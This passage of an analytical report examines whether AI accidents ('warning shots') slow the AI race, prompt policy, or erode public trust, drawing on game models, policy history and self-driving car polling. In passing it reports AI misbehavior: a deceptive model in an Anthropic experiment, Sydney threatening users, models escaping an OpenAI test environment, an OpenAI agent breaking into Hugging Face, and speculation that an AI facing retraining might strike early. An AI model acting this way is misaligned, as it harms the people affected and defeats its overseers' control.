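In this basic version, a warning shot that makes people expect a worse catastrophe has no effect on the race. Tan predicts acceleration only when a competitor believes its own system is safer than its rival's, because following would then expose it to the riskier system. If it puts the chance that its own system is safe at 80 percent and its rival's at 70 percent, the gain from leading is 75 when a catastrophe would cause a loss of 50, but 170 when the loss would be 1,000. A warning shot that makes this competitor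 expect a larger loss therefore gives it more reason to hurry.

Making only the leader liable would reverse the result, because it would lower the leader's payoff but not the follower's. In the invented example with equally safe systems, the leader has a 20 percent chance of having to pay, so any penalty above 350 would outweigh the gain of 70 and make following the better choice. Tan sets a higher target of twice *D*, because the catastrophe would hurt both competitors and the leader would otherwise ignore the harm to its rival.

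Tan concedes that nobody could put up that much money, but argues that smaller penalties would still help. The leader would have to set the money aside in advance, because a catastrophe might leave no court to collect it, and would lose it for deploying a system without independent safety certification. Splitting the prize equally would also work, because the leader would pay the cost of deployment and gain no advantage. A warning shot could therefore slow the race by frightening governments into adopting such measures. In a race between the United States and China, however, no authority could impose a penalty on either.

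The result also requires that the winner takes nearly everything and that a catastrophe hurts both sides equally. Its most important assumption is that if one side holds back, the other will go ahead. If both could hold back and each end up with zero, a competitor that would lose 1,000 in a catastrophe would choose between zero and −130, and the danger would deter it. Tan accepts that nuclear deterrence works this way, because a country that does not strike first can expect to survive.

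Abraham, Kavner and Moon were more hopeful in a 2025 RAND study. They modeled the choice before a race begins and found that both sides can settle on restraint when the harm from a catastrophe would outweigh the advantage of being first. Tan replies that the race has already started. The disagreement is partly about whether each side could trust the other to stop. Tan expects monitoring to calm the early stages of the race, but thinks it could set off a rush near the end, when one side sees that the other is about to deploy.

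Another problem with applying the model to accidents is that Tan treats a warning shot only as news about how bad a catastrophe would be. A real accident would probably also make people think a catastrophe was more likely. If both sides in the invented example lowered their estimate of safety from 80 to 40 percent, the gain from leading would fall from 70 to 30. They would still want to race, but less strongly, and a smaller penalty would stop them. An accident could therefore slow the race if it made developers doubt their own systems, or speed it up if they blamed it on a careless rival.

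Tan's evidence does not settle which is more likely. Tan points out that the race between the US and China sped up in 2024 and 2025 while experts were warning of catastrophe, but those warnings were forecasts, and the claim about warning shots is about what happens after an accident.

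## The case that a failure changes little unless the ground is prepared

Tan assumes that governments and companies change their plans in response to news of an accident. Many people doubt that this happens by default. They expect a failure to alarm the public for a few months and then drop out of the news, changing little unless somebody had already explained the danger and worked out a response.

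### The issue-attention cycle

The economist Anthony Downs gave this pattern its best-known description in "Up and Down with Ecology", a 1972 article about environmentalism. His opening claim, which the blog post *Issue-attention cycle* (2018) reprints, is that American attention "rarely remains sharply focused upon any one domestic issue for very long", even when the problem is important and continuing. He described five stages:

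1. The harm exists, but few people notice it apart from experts and those it hurts.
2. A dramatic event alarms the public, and people are confident that the problem can be solved.
3. People realize how much a solution would cost, and who would have to give something up.
4. Interest gradually declines as people become discouraged or bored and another issue takes over.
5. The problem gets only occasional attention, although programs created in the second stage may survive.

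Simonpoli (2023) gives the murder of George Floyd as an example of the second stage. Racism in America persists, but it gets less attention now than it did just after the murder.

Downs thought that only some problems go through the cycle. The most likely ones hurt a minority of people, arise from arrangements that benefit many others, and aren't exciting enough to hold attention for long. Most AI failures fit this description. Few people have been in a robotaxi crash, for example, and many more stand to gain from the technology.

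The cycle helps explain why Kingdon thought a proposal had to be ready beforehand, since public alarm may last for months while a new law or agency takes years to design.

Downs left it unclear whether the public notices the costs before or after the government acts. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) points out that the order matters a great deal. An agency that already exists has staff, a budget and clients to defend it, so it won't disappear just because people lose interest.

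To test the idea, Peters and Hogwood recorded 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the US government created, replaced or abolished a federal organization. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. Where the data covered both sides of the peak, activity was on average 66 percent higher after it than before. Agencies also tended to have successors. In commerce, 76 percent of the changes in the 1940s were replacements of existing organizations, up from 38 percent in the 1930s.

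These figures suggest that a burst of attention can have lasting effects if it produces an institution. They don't show that the institutions worked, and Peters and Hogwood acknowledge that a reorganization may change only the organization chart. Counting by decade is also too coarse to show what happens in the months after a single accident.

### Why people may miss a warning shot

Some people who fear an AI catastrophe hope for a warning shot, a smaller disaster that they think would prove them right and make governments listen. In *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry*, Holly Elmore (2025) calls this hope callous and mistaken. Elmore founded PauseAI US, which campaigns for a pause in developing the most advanced AI. In her view, a disaster teaches people something only if they already have a framework for interpreting it.

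Elmore asks readers to imagine an AI that controls intensive-care machines and kills several thousand patients because it decides that this would reduce costs and suffering. The news covers one hospital at a time. One hospital blames a power outage and another a bad software update, while a victim's family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the real cause, much of the public has lost interest. Some of those who accept the finding start arguing about end-of-life care instead of AI. The next incident like it worries people less because they have heard of one before.

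According to Elmore, a warning shot works only if people already know that this kind of event would mean AI is dangerous and needs urgent action, recognize it quickly when it happens, and see what to do next. Her example of success is her own reaction to ChatGPT, where she says "most of the action happened beforehand in my head". She already knew the debate about whether machines could ever use language as people do, so when she saw ChatGPT hold a conversation, she concluded at once that AI would surpass humans in her lifetime. She left her job and founded PauseAI US months later.

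One person's conversion is weak evidence about the public, and Elmore's examples of failed warning shots are also open to question. One is an Anthropic experiment in which a model behaved deceptively, and experts then argued about whether this was the behavior they had feared. In a comment on Elmore's essay, Stefan Torges objects that a research result like this isn't a shock. He thinks ChatGPT was one, because it set off a flurry of policymaking, though not much of it lasted.

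The Hugging Face breach avoided the confusion of Elmore's hospital scenario, largely because OpenAI recognized its part in the failure and admitted it.

Even when the cause is clear, people may disagree about whether an event was a warning. Another comment on Elmore's essay quotes the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who calls a warning shot "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". If nothing terrible has happened yet, the same event can look like a narrow escape to one person and a minor bug to another. Gwern was writing about Sydney, the persona of a Microsoft chatbot that threatened users in 2023. Many people found the threats funny because Sydney couldn't carry them out. A promise to worry after a warning shot can therefore become circular, because people may have to find an event worrying before they count it as a warning.

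One remedy is to agree which events would count, and what should follow, before anyone has a reason to explain a particular event away. Elmore is wary of specific scenarios, because AI could cause harm in too many ways to list and the public may mistake an example for a prediction. She would rather spread the general view that developers should pause anything that might be dangerous while someone investigates. That view covers more cases than a list, but it leaves more room to argue about whether a given failure is serious enough to justify a pause.

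### When the wrong system gets the blame

An alarmed public may also act against the wrong danger. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, want governments to stop companies from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. In *Will there be warning shots?*, on the book's website, they argue that a superintelligence capable of killing everyone would not make a clumsy attempt that people could stop. Any disaster people survive would therefore almost certainly come from a much weaker system, and the public may draw the wrong lesson from it.

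If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, Yudkowsky and Soares expect that AI companies might blame the terrorist and ask to build better AI for defense. A pandemic would also be hard to trace to AI. Scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 came from, and proving that an AI had helped design a virus might depend on whether a company had kept the relevant conversations and was willing to hand them over.

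Cyberattacks may be easier to trace to AI, but the obvious response is again to buy more AI for defense. The attacks that alarm the public aren't necessarily the most sophisticated. A ransom attack on the Colonial Pipeline in 2021 led to fuel shortages and panic buying in the United States. Hackers who cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours in 2015 attracted much less attention outside the security field.

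The claim about weak systems assumes that a dangerous AI would wait until it could win. An AI that expects its developer to retrain or replace it might act too early. Current systems are very good at some tasks and poor at others, so a system might also overestimate its chances of winning. One of the models that escaped OpenAI's test environment was so new that it had not been released, though Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that it was nowhere near a superintelligence.

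Yudkowsky and Soares separately object to the idea that AI developers will learn from failures as engineers do. After a fire killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA traced the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaky coolant line, in a cabin filled with pure oxygen. The engineers understood every part of the spacecraft, so they could correct the design. When an AI misbehaves, its developer usually retrains it until the behavior becomes rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong inside it. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, better accident investigators won't be enough for AI, because nobody yet understands the systems well enough to investigate them fully.

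### Warnings from other technologies

*Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), by the research group AI Impacts, lists events that campaigners used to argue that a technology or industry was dangerous. The group rated how relevant each event was to the danger the campaigners had in mind.

| Event | Relevance | Harm | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | High | Too small to measure | Reinforced US safety rules that were already tightening |
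| Ozone hole, 1985 | High | Significant across a region | A global treaty phasing out the chemicals responsible |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | High | Catastrophic locally | Two treaties on nuclear accidents |
| Mad cow disease, 1995 | Low | Significant across a region | Opposition to genetically modified crops |
| Cloning of Dolly the sheep, 1997 | Low | None | Opposition to genetically modified crops |
| Possible laboratory origin of COVID-19, 2019 | Unclear | Significant worldwide | No significant change in policy on risky virus research |

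The amount of harm does not explain which events led to treaties. Chernobyl and the 2011 Fukushima accident both received the highest rating on the international scale for nuclear accidents. Chernobyl's fallout crossed Europe, and instruments in Sweden detected it before the Soviet Union admitted the accident. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), to which both Cold War blocs already belonged, had two treaties ready for signature within five months. Fukushima did most of its damage inside Japan. Germany decided to close its nuclear plants in response, but internationally, governments agreed only on a voluntary action plan.

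Even more preparation preceded the ozone treaty. Chemists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons, used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy ozone. Governments signed a framework agreement in March 1985, two months before British scientists published their discovery of the ozone hole. The chemical company DuPont was developing substitutes and came to support regulation. The Montreal Protocol, which phased out the chemicals, followed in 1987.

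In these successes, the harm had a clear cause and crossed borders, and governments' interests were close enough for a deal. There was also a workable remedy and an international body to run the talks. AI has no equivalent of the IAEA, and the United States and China are competing to lead the field. But an existing institution doesn't guarantee success. The World Health Organization already existed when COVID-19 began, yet its members took more than three years to negotiate a pandemic agreement, which the United States did not join.

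We should not read too much into so few cases. People remember these events because they were important, and governments' readiness to cooperate is easier to see after they have signed a treaty. The case of genetically modified crops also shows that an irrelevant warning can change policy. AI Impacts reports that opposition to the crops rose sharply in many European countries between 1996 and 1999. Campaigners persuaded supermarkets to stop selling them, and national bans amounted to a moratorium across the European Union. Other causes may have mattered more than mad cow disease or Dolly, and AI Impacts warns that it did not research every example thoroughly.

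Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a disaster involving a weak AI could lead to limits on stronger ones. They compare this to the US invasion of Iraq after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Iraq's government had little to do with the attacks, but some American officials already wanted to overthrow it.

A failure that brings only modest change can also prepare the ground for a later failure to bring more. After Three Mile Island, American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect plants and compare their performance. When Chernobyl exploded seven years later, plant operators around the world modeled their own association on the institute. Medical research followed a similar course. In 1964, the public learned that doctors in New York had injected elderly patients with live cancer cells without their consent. AI Impacts reports that this led to hearings,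 lawsuits and some new hospital review committees. A national law on human research came only in 1974, after two further scandals.

In 2026, some supporters of AI regulation rejected all these comparisons. They argued that a nuclear accident or an oil spill mostly threatened people other than politicians, so politicians could wait for one before acting, but a single AI failure could kill the politicians too. They expected politicians who understood this to treat AI as they would a possible war, and thought public education or a less harmful incident, such as the Hugging Face breach, might be enough to make them act. They pointed out that governments recognized the power of nuclear weapons before anyone had detonated one.

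The nuclear example also counts against the argument, because the governments that first recognized this power responded by trying to build the weapons. After the Second World War, the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted complete nuclear disarmament but could not agree on how. The argument also assumes that politicians will come to believe in the danger without seeing it, which is what the two sides disagree about.

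### Car crashes and deepfakes

In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), including McGregor, tracked reports of AI failures over time with methods that health agencies use to follow an epidemic when data are incomplete. Their main source was the AI Incident Database. They assigned each month to a phase, such as "rapid expansion" when the number of incidents was rising or "endemic" when harm persisted at a steady level.

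The data on automated vehicles, including Teslas with driver assistance, cover 75 incidents from July 2014 to February 2025. Reports rose after the first Autopilot death in 2016 and again after the Uber death in 2018, but both times returned to their usual level within 6 to 12 months.

The falling number of reports fits two explanations. The press may have lost interest, as Downs's cycle would predict, or the companies may have responded because they feared regulators, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, as Abraham and colleagues think. The numbers are also very small. There were no incidents in 57 percent of months, and never more than four in a month. Under the study's rules, a single incident after two empty months could count as rapid expansion.

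Abraham and colleagues also compared reported incidents in the six months before and after 17 events, which included three fatal crashes and eight regulatory actions. None of the events had a statistically significant effect, and reports changed in the direction the researchers expected after only six. Average reports fell after the Uber death, possibly because Uber stopped testing so soon afterward that the comparison mixed the effect of the death with the effect of the halt in testing. With so few incidents, though, the test could easily have missed a real effect.

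#### Press reports and official records

California requires companies testing automated vehicles to report every collision within ten days, so Abraham and colleagues could check the press-based database against an official record from 2019 onward. The correlation between the monthly figures was 0.123, which means the official figures account for about 1.5 percent of the variation in the press-based ones. Allowing for late reporting raised the correlation to 0.199 at most, which was still not statistically significant.

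Some mismatch is expected because the database includes crashes outside California and Teslas with a human driver, while the official record includes minor collisions that few journalists would cover. Still, a drop in press reports after a shock is not good evidence that harm has fallen.

Cruise is a clear example. It stopped its robotaxis in October 2023 after California suspended its permit, and its officially reported collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. But over the next six months the press-based database recorded more incidents on average, because the affair attracted so much coverage. Anyone relying on the database would have concluded that the danger was growing, even though Cruise's cars were off the road.

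The official figures can mislead too, since parking a fleet reduces crashes without making the cars safer. A better measure is crashes or incidents per mile, but Abraham and colleagues had mileage only for December 2020 to November 2024. The rate of press-reported incidents fell over that period, but the drop was not statistically significant. The official crash record they used begins too late to show whether the deaths in 2016 and 2018 led to safer driving.

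#### Why deepfakes did not follow the same path

Deepfakes are realistic fake images, audio or video made with AI. Abraham and colleagues examined 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. They adjusted the numbers for public interest, measured by Google searches, and for the availability of deepfake software, measured by the popularity of eight programs on the code-sharing site GitHub. The adjusted risk jumped in March 2022 and, in their main analysis, stayed high for the remaining 43 months.

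The 43-month figure is less solid than it seems because it is an average over the whole period. Dividing the same data more finely shows an adjusted risk close to its long-run average from February 2025, when incidents were most frequent but the software had also become much more popular. The unadjusted count stayed near zero through 2022 and surged in 2023. Even so, deepfake incidents did not fade within a year as the vehicle incidents had.

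Abraham and colleagues attribute the difference to who controls the technology. A few companies operate automated vehicles, in identifiable fleets and with government permits, so after the Uber crash, "when a regulator called, someone answered." But thousands of people had copied deepfake software before any authority was ready to control it, and no regulator can recall all the copies.

They find some support for this in the effects of 22 deepfake policies. The adjusted risk fell significantly after TikTok updated its rules in August 2020, but not after the EU's AI Act entered into force or after governments signed the Bletchley Declaration, a 2023 statement on AI safety. A platform can remove a video even if nobody can find the person who made it. But the database recorded only about one deepfake incident every three months in 2020, so the TikTok result depends on very few cases.

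Control of the technology is a plausible explanation, but vehicles and deepfakes differ in other ways. Robotaxi companies want to avoid crashes, whereas fraudsters use deepfakes to deceive people on purpose. After a scandal, the companies may become more careful, while fraudsters may learn a new technique.

AI agents could follow either path. OpenAI was running the agent that broke into Hugging Face, so officials knew which company to question. If a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, a later failure may involve a copy whose operator nobody can identify, and the developer cannot withdraw the other copies.

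## Whether public trust falls, spreads to other makers and recovers

Press reports of vehicle incidents returned to their usual level within a year of the fatal Uber crash in March 2018, but the public's fear of self-driving cars lasted longer. AAA, an association of American motorists, found that 63 percent of drivers were afraid to ride in one three months before the crash, 73 percent a month after and 71 percent a year after.

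Pollsters use the word "trust" loosely, to cover whether people think a technology is safe, whether they like the companies that make it and whether they are willing to use it. These answers don't always change together. In October 2026 most Americans thought AI was developing too fast, and most also used it every week.

### How far trust falls

AAA has repeated its question often enough to show what happens between famous accidents as well as just after them.

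| AAA survey | Afraid to ride | New case since the last figure |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 78% | First known Autopilot death |
| December 2017 | 63% | None |
| April 2018 | 73% | Uber test car |
| Early 2019 | 71% | None |
| 2022 | 55% | None |
| Early 2023 | 68% | None |
| 2025 | 61% | Cruise robotaxi |

Polls changed little after the first Autopilot death. AAA described the 78 percent as unchanged from a year earlier, according to Fortune (2017), although the death had become public in between. The consulting firm AlixPartners polled more than 1,500 Americans in mid-July 2016, about two weeks after the news broke. Fortune's *How the Tesla Autopilot Crash Has Affected Public Opinion on Self-Driving Cars* (2016) reports that interest in self-driving cars fell by about three percentage points in six weeks, while awareness of them rose by about ten. A Boston Consulting Group survey that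 month found that 48 percent of Americans would try a fully self-driving car, slightly fewer than the year before.

Opinion moved much more in 2018. Fear had been easing until then, and AAA estimated in December 2017 that 20 million more drivers would trust a self-driving car than a year earlier, as Korosec reported in *A Majority of U.S. Drivers Still Don’t Trust Self-Driving Cars* (2018). Four months later, the share of all drivers who were afraid had risen ten points, reversing two-thirds of that improvement. The share rose most among millennials, from 49 to 64 percent, according to Korosec's *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn* (2018). If AAA polled about 1,000 people each time, chance alone could produce a difference of about four points, so the ten-point rise was very probably real.

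A second pollster found a similar change with a different question. Morning Consult's *Americans Less Trusting of Self-Driving Safety Following High-Profile Accidents* (2018) compares two surveys of about 2,200 adults each. The share who thought self-driving cars were less safe than human drivers rose from 36 percent in January to 50 percent by the start of April, while the share who thought they were safer fell from 33 percent to 27 percent.

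The two deaths may have had different effects because of who died. The Tesla driver killed in 2016 had chosen to use Autopilot, whereas Elaine Herzberg was crossing a road and had made no such choice. In AAA's April 2018 survey, 63 percent of adults said they would feel less safe walking or cycling near a self-driving car. This result fits the explanation but doesn't prove it.

Five days after the Uber crash, a Tesla using Autopilot hit a highway median near Mountain View, California, and its driver died. Both deaths fell between AAA's two surveys and between Morning Consult's two, so the polls can show that opinion changed but not how much each event contributed. Morning Consult found that 60 percent of adults had heard at least something about the Uber crash and 40 percent about the Tesla crash, so the Uber crash probably affected opinion more. People may also have reacted to the Arizona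 governor's decision to suspend Uber's testing in the days after the crash.

Comparing people who had heard about the crash with people who hadn't would not help much, because those who follow news about self-driving cars probably differ from everyone else in age, income and interest in technology, and may have held different opinions before the crash.

The size of the effect also depends on what would have happened without the two deaths. Fear fell by 15 points over roughly ten months of 2017. If it had kept falling at that rate, it would have reached about 57 percent by April 2018, and the effect of the deaths would be 16 points instead of 10. But if the December figure was unusually low, part of the rise was a return to normal, and the deaths raised fear by less than 10 points.

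Fear of self-driving cars can rise just as sharply without a famous crash. *Fear of Self-Driving Cars on the Rise* (Puma, 2023) reports AAA's finding that fear rose from 55 percent in 2022 to 68 percent in early 2023. That is a bigger increase than the one after the Uber death. AAA based the later figure on 949 interviews (Hope, 2023, *AAA Survey Finds Fear of Self-Driving Cars Is Increasing*), so chance is an unlikely explanation. Autopilot crashes continued throughout this period, but the Cruise crash was still months away. If it had happened in late 2022, many people would surely have blamed it for the entire increase.

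### Whether distrust spreads to other makers

*Spillover* is the spread of lost trust or value from the company that failed to other companies or to AI as a whole. The 2018 polls show some spillover, because AAA and Morning Consult asked about self-driving cars in general, not Uber's in particular. Amitai Bin-Nun, who worked for a group that supports self-driving cars, complained to Morning Consult that the public had "lumped together" Uber's test car and Tesla's driver assistance.

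Experiments can test this more directly, because researchers decide who hears about which failure. In *Algorithmic Transference*, Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) ran 13 studies with 3,724 participants in total, and registered their plans in advance so that they could not adjust the analysis to suit the results. Some participants read about an algorithm that made a mistake in government work, such as calculating disability benefits. Others read about a person who made a mistake in the same kind of job. The participants then judged whether a different algorithm, or a different person, would fail too.

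People generalized from one algorithm to another more than they did from one person to another, which the researchers call algorithmic transference. They attribute it to people's tendency to see members of other groups as more alike than members of their own. In a preliminary test, 300 people rated how far they belonged to the same group as various algorithms and human officials, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 1.86 for the algorithms and 5.34 for the humans. The average gap between a person's two ratings was 1.7 times the standard deviation of those gaps, which is a very large difference (d = 1.7).

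That figure measures how people classify algorithms, and the effect on their predictions may be much smaller. Most of the studies aimed for 100 participants in each group. In a simple comparison of two groups that size, even a fairly modest difference of about 0.28 standard deviations is enough to be statistically significant.

When Longoni and colleagues drew participants' attention to the differences between algorithms, the effect weakened, which supported their explanation. They also found that the spread of distrust could make people less inclined to apply for public services. This matters more than a poor opinion of algorithms alone, because citizens can rarely choose whether a person or an algorithm handles their claim, so those who distrust algorithms may decide not to claim at all.

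The experiments are limited as evidence about robotaxis or chatbots. Participants responded just after reading about a failure, so we can't tell from the results how long the effect lasts. The algorithms in the stories also had no well-known brand. A passenger in San Francisco could tell a Cruise car from a Waymo, and might find it easier to blame one and keep using the other.

Generalizing from one AI system to another can also be reasonable. If one human driver runs a red light, we learn little about other drivers. But thousands of cars in a robotaxi fleet may run the same software, so a fault in one is probably a fault in all of them. Many companies also build their products on the same few AI models. Generalizing is a mistake when the systems have little in common, and Longoni and colleagues point out that government algorithms usually come from different contractors or separate agencies.

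#### Forgiving a machine without trusting it

People sometimes judge harm less harshly when a machine causes it. Longoni and colleagues describe research from 2020 by Awad and others, and separately by Gill, in which people considered harm to pedestrians more permissible when an automated vehicle caused it than when they themselves or an ordinary driver did. Other research found that people respond less angrily to a company's scandal when an algorithm was at fault, and are less outraged by discrimination from an algorithm than from a person.

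Trust follows a different pattern from blame. After seeing an adviser make a mistake, people reduce their use of its advice more if it is an algorithm than if it is a human, unless they believe the algorithm can learn. The two patterns are compatible because blame depends on what someone intended or should have known, while trust is a prediction about what will happen next. A person can believe that nobody meant harm when a self-driving car crashed and still refuse to ride in one like it. An apology may therefore do less to restore trust in a company's software than in a careless employee, because users want to know whether the fault is still there.

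The loss of trust also depends on the kind of mistake. *Human Learning about AI* (2024) presents laboratory experiments on how people judge an AI system's overall ability from its performance on particular tasks. Its main hypothesis is that people judge a task's difficulty by how hard it is for humans, so they find a failure at an easy task especially revealing. This could explain why some failures damage trust so much. Almost any driver would recognize a woman pushing a bicycle, or know to stop after running someone over. But a task that is easy for people may be hard for a machine that is excellent at other things, so one such mistake can make a generally safe system look incompetent.

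#### Where the spread stops

Distrust has not spread to every kind of automation. Each summer from 2019 to 2025, the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety surveyed about 2,000 people from a panel designed to represent the United States (*Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025*, 2026). Trust in fully self-driving cars (Levels 4 and 5) declined over the period, while trust in Level 2 driver assistance and comfort with driverless trains rose.

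This is surprising if trust follows the number of deaths, since the Autopilot deaths all involved a Level 2 system and the Cruise crash killed nobody. One likely reason is that most newer cars have some driver assistance, so people know it from daily use. They also keep their hands on the controls, or at least believe they can take over in time. In 2025, 47 percent of drivers were very or extremely concerned that a Level 2 system would malfunction, compared with 81 percent for a car with no human control. The growing trust in driver assistance has a safety downside, because overreliance on it contributes to crashes.

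Evidence about individual companies is thinner, but it suggests that a maker can lose some goodwill and still be trusted more than its rivals. After one Autopilot crash, Tesla's score for general impression fell from 14.2 to 8.8 in polling by YouGov, which tracks opinions of brands, while another YouGov score slipped only from 18.6 to 17.9. In 2016, after the first Autopilot death, AlixPartners found that people trusted Silicon Valley companies, including Tesla, more than traditional carmakers to supply self-driving software.

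Spillover changes companies' incentives to be safe. If one company's crash lowers trust in all of them, that company bears only part of the harm from its own carelessness, and careful companies lose trust over a failure they did not cause. The careful companies therefore also have a reason to watch the others. American nuclear companies were in this position when they founded their inspection institute after Three Mile Island.

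### How long distrust lasts

A year after the Uber death, 71 percent of people feared self-driving cars, down from 73 percent in April 2018, a difference small enough to be chance. Greg Brannon, AAA's director of automotive engineering, suggested to Middleton (2019) that people might still be paying close attention to incidents, or might simply have a "fear of the unknown". By 2022 the figure had dropped to 55 percent, below its level before the crash. If AAA's figures are comparable, the rise in fear after the crash lasted more than a year but was gone within four.

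AAA's 2019 and 2025 polls may not be fully comparable. AASHTO Journal's *AAA Survey* describes the 2019 poll as a telephone survey. By 2025 AAA was using a panel of 888 adults, chosen to cover about 97 percent of American households, according to Kelley Blue Book. People may answer differently without an interviewer on the phone.

One sign of this is that more people say they are unsure about self-driving cars. In April 2018, just after the Uber death, 73 percent were afraid to ride in one, 20 percent would trust the car and 7 percent were unsure. InsideEVs reports that in 2025, 61 percent were afraid, 13 percent would trust the car and 26 percent were unsure. Among people with an opinion, the share who were afraid rose from 78 to 82 percent. The overall fall in fear came from people becoming undecided, or from a survey that made it easier to say so.

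Surveys do not clearly show that the Cruise crash reduced public trust in self-driving cars. The share of people who would trust one fell from 15 percent in 2022 to 9 percent in 2024, a few months after the crash, then rose to 13 percent in 2025 (the last two figures are from Puma, *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists*). But fear had already jumped in early 2023, so the crash cannot explain the whole decline. The four-point rise could also be due to chance in a survey this size.

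The AAA Foundation's surveys, which cover the same years with larger samples, show trust in driverless cars declining gradually instead of dropping once and then recovering. The foundation thinks press coverage of robotaxis may be responsible, including stories about cars that passed stopped school buses or drove through police scenes, but it did not test this. Respondents watched a video explaining the levels of automation before they answered, and the foundation counted only drivers who said they understood at least some of it, so their opinions may be better informed than the public's.

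The 316 drivers whom the foundation surveyed twice give better evidence of people changing their minds. They were asked in 2019 or 2020, and again in 2024 or 2025, which level of automation they would be most comfortable owning. More than half of those who first chose Level 4 or 5 later chose something lower. Some of that drop could come from random variation in answers, since people at the top of a scale can only move down. But the foundation's breakdown implies that about 54 people left the top two levels and only 27 joined them. The share choosing Level 4 or 5 therefore fell from 34 to 25 percent, while the share choosing Level 2 rose from 24 to 32 percent. These drivers may not represent the country, and in the full surveys the decline in preference for Levels 4 and 5 was not statistically significant.

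#### Experience as a remedy

Trust is higher where robotaxis operate. In 2024, JD Power, a consumer research company, found that 20 percent of the general public with no experience of robotaxis had confidence in them. In cities that had the service, the figure was 34 percent even among people who had never taken a ride. The five cities studied included San Francisco, where the Cruise crash had happened the year before. Seeing thousands of uneventful journeys may offset the memory of a crash. But companies may also prefer to launch in cities whose residents already like new technology, which could explain some of the difference.

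YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026), a survey of 1,112 American adults in May 2026, found that only 4 percent had ridden in a driverless car and another 32 percent would want to. Axios' *Poll* (2026) reported that 58 percent of Denver voters who had never taken a robotaxi said they were unlikely to, while 32 percent said they were likely to. Trust also depends on the car's task. JD Power found in 2026 that 54 percent of consumers had high trust in a self-driving vehicle to pick up food, but only 31 percent had high trust in one to transport children.

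Enthusiasm seems to be growing anyway. In the May 2026 survey, 32 percent were enthusiastic about the development of driverless cars, up from 26 percent in March 2025, in YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2025), and 25 percent in September 2025, in a second YouGov survey of the same name (2025). The increase since September is slightly more than chance would explain. Even so, 69 percent were worried about the cars, and 65 percent thought it was safer to ride with an average human driver, while 7 percent thought a driverless car was safer.

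Those beliefs are hard to reconcile with Waymo's low rate of injury crashes. The question was about driverless cars in general, so respondents may have been thinking of less careful companies. But if a long record of safe driving hardly changes people's beliefs about safety, distrust after an accident may persist long after engineers have fixed the fault.

Distrust can also arise without a local accident. None of the five main cases took place in Britain, yet 73 percent of Britons were uneasy about driverless cars in late 2026. That was the highest figure among the eight countries in YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*.

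### The AI agent incidents of 2026

The Hugging Face breach in July 2026 tested whether the same thing would happen with AI that isn't in a car. *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026), from the progressive polling project Navigator Research, reports that 42 percent of Americans viewed AI favorably and 51 percent unfavorably in September, a net score of −9. In October 1–5 polling, the figures were 46 and 45 percent, a net score of +1.

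There are good reasons to doubt that the low September score was a reaction to the agent incidents, and if it was, the reaction faded very quickly. The September poll came about two months after the Hugging Face breach, and also in September, several heads of AI companies called for the technology to slow down. People may have been responding to those warnings, which were probably easier to follow than a story about stolen credentials. Shortly before the October poll, President Trump held a summit with technology companies and argued that they should regulate themselves.

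Chance could also account for much of the change. If Navigator interviewed about 1,000 people each time, the net score could move by around eight points without any real shift in opinion, so a ten-point rise is only just convincing. The 22-point rise among older men is even less reliable because it comes from only part of the sample. Their October score of +12 was close to their December 2025 score of +10, which suggests that September's score was the unusual one.

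People still worried about AI even as they viewed it more favorably. A poll by the Associated Press and the research center NORC, published on October 8, found that 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). If both polls describe the same public, at least one American in ten both liked AI and thought it was developing too fast. Navigator found that 75 percent were concerned about people using AI for harm such as cyberattacks, while 67 percent found AI's ability to detect such attacks appealing.

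#### Disliking the makers and using the product

The public views the people who make AI less favorably than AI itself. Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026) describes surveys in Europe and the United States in which distrust extended from the technology to the executives promoting it. In Navigator's October poll, Elon Musk's net score was −20 and Mark Zuckerberg's was −26, while AI's was +1. The two men's scores reflect more than AI, since both are famous for other businesses and Musk is also famous for his politics, with a net score of +31 among Republicans.

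Less than three months after OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face, the company's head, Sam Altman, had a net score of −9, but 65 percent of Americans did not know who he was. Eighty-three percent did not know who Dario Amodei of Anthropic was. Many people may know ChatGPT or OpenAI without knowing who runs the company, so they could still blame OpenAI for a failure. But a public that cannot tell the makers apart is more likely to hold a failure against AI as a whole, as Longoni and colleagues' participants did.

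Meanwhile, Navigator found that the share of Americans using AI at least weekly rose seven points from December 2025 to 56 percent in October 2026. Among those with an unfavorable view of AI, 35 percent used it, so roughly one American in six both disliked AI and used it.

The public's impression of Waymo similarly got worse during 2026 while more people considered using it, according to YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* (2026). As the service reaches more cities, more people can realistically imagine taking a ride, whatever they think of the company. With chatbots, people may also have little choice, because employers and software companies build AI into tools they already use. The agent incidents also gave users no strong personal reason to stop using chatbots. The Hugging Face breach harmed another company, whereas robotaxi passengers have to worry about their own safety.

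This weakens one way failures might lead to safer AI. A company that loses customers after an accident has a reason to prevent the next one. If customers disapprove but stay, the company loses little revenue, and their disapproval has to bring change through politics. In YouGov's May 2026 survey, 71 percent of Americans wanted more regulation of driverless cars and 6 percent wanted less. But when Navigator asked whom they trusted to handle AI, 44 percent chose neither party or did not know, compared with 26 percent on jobs and the economy and 20 percent on immigration.

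## Whether investors leave after an accident

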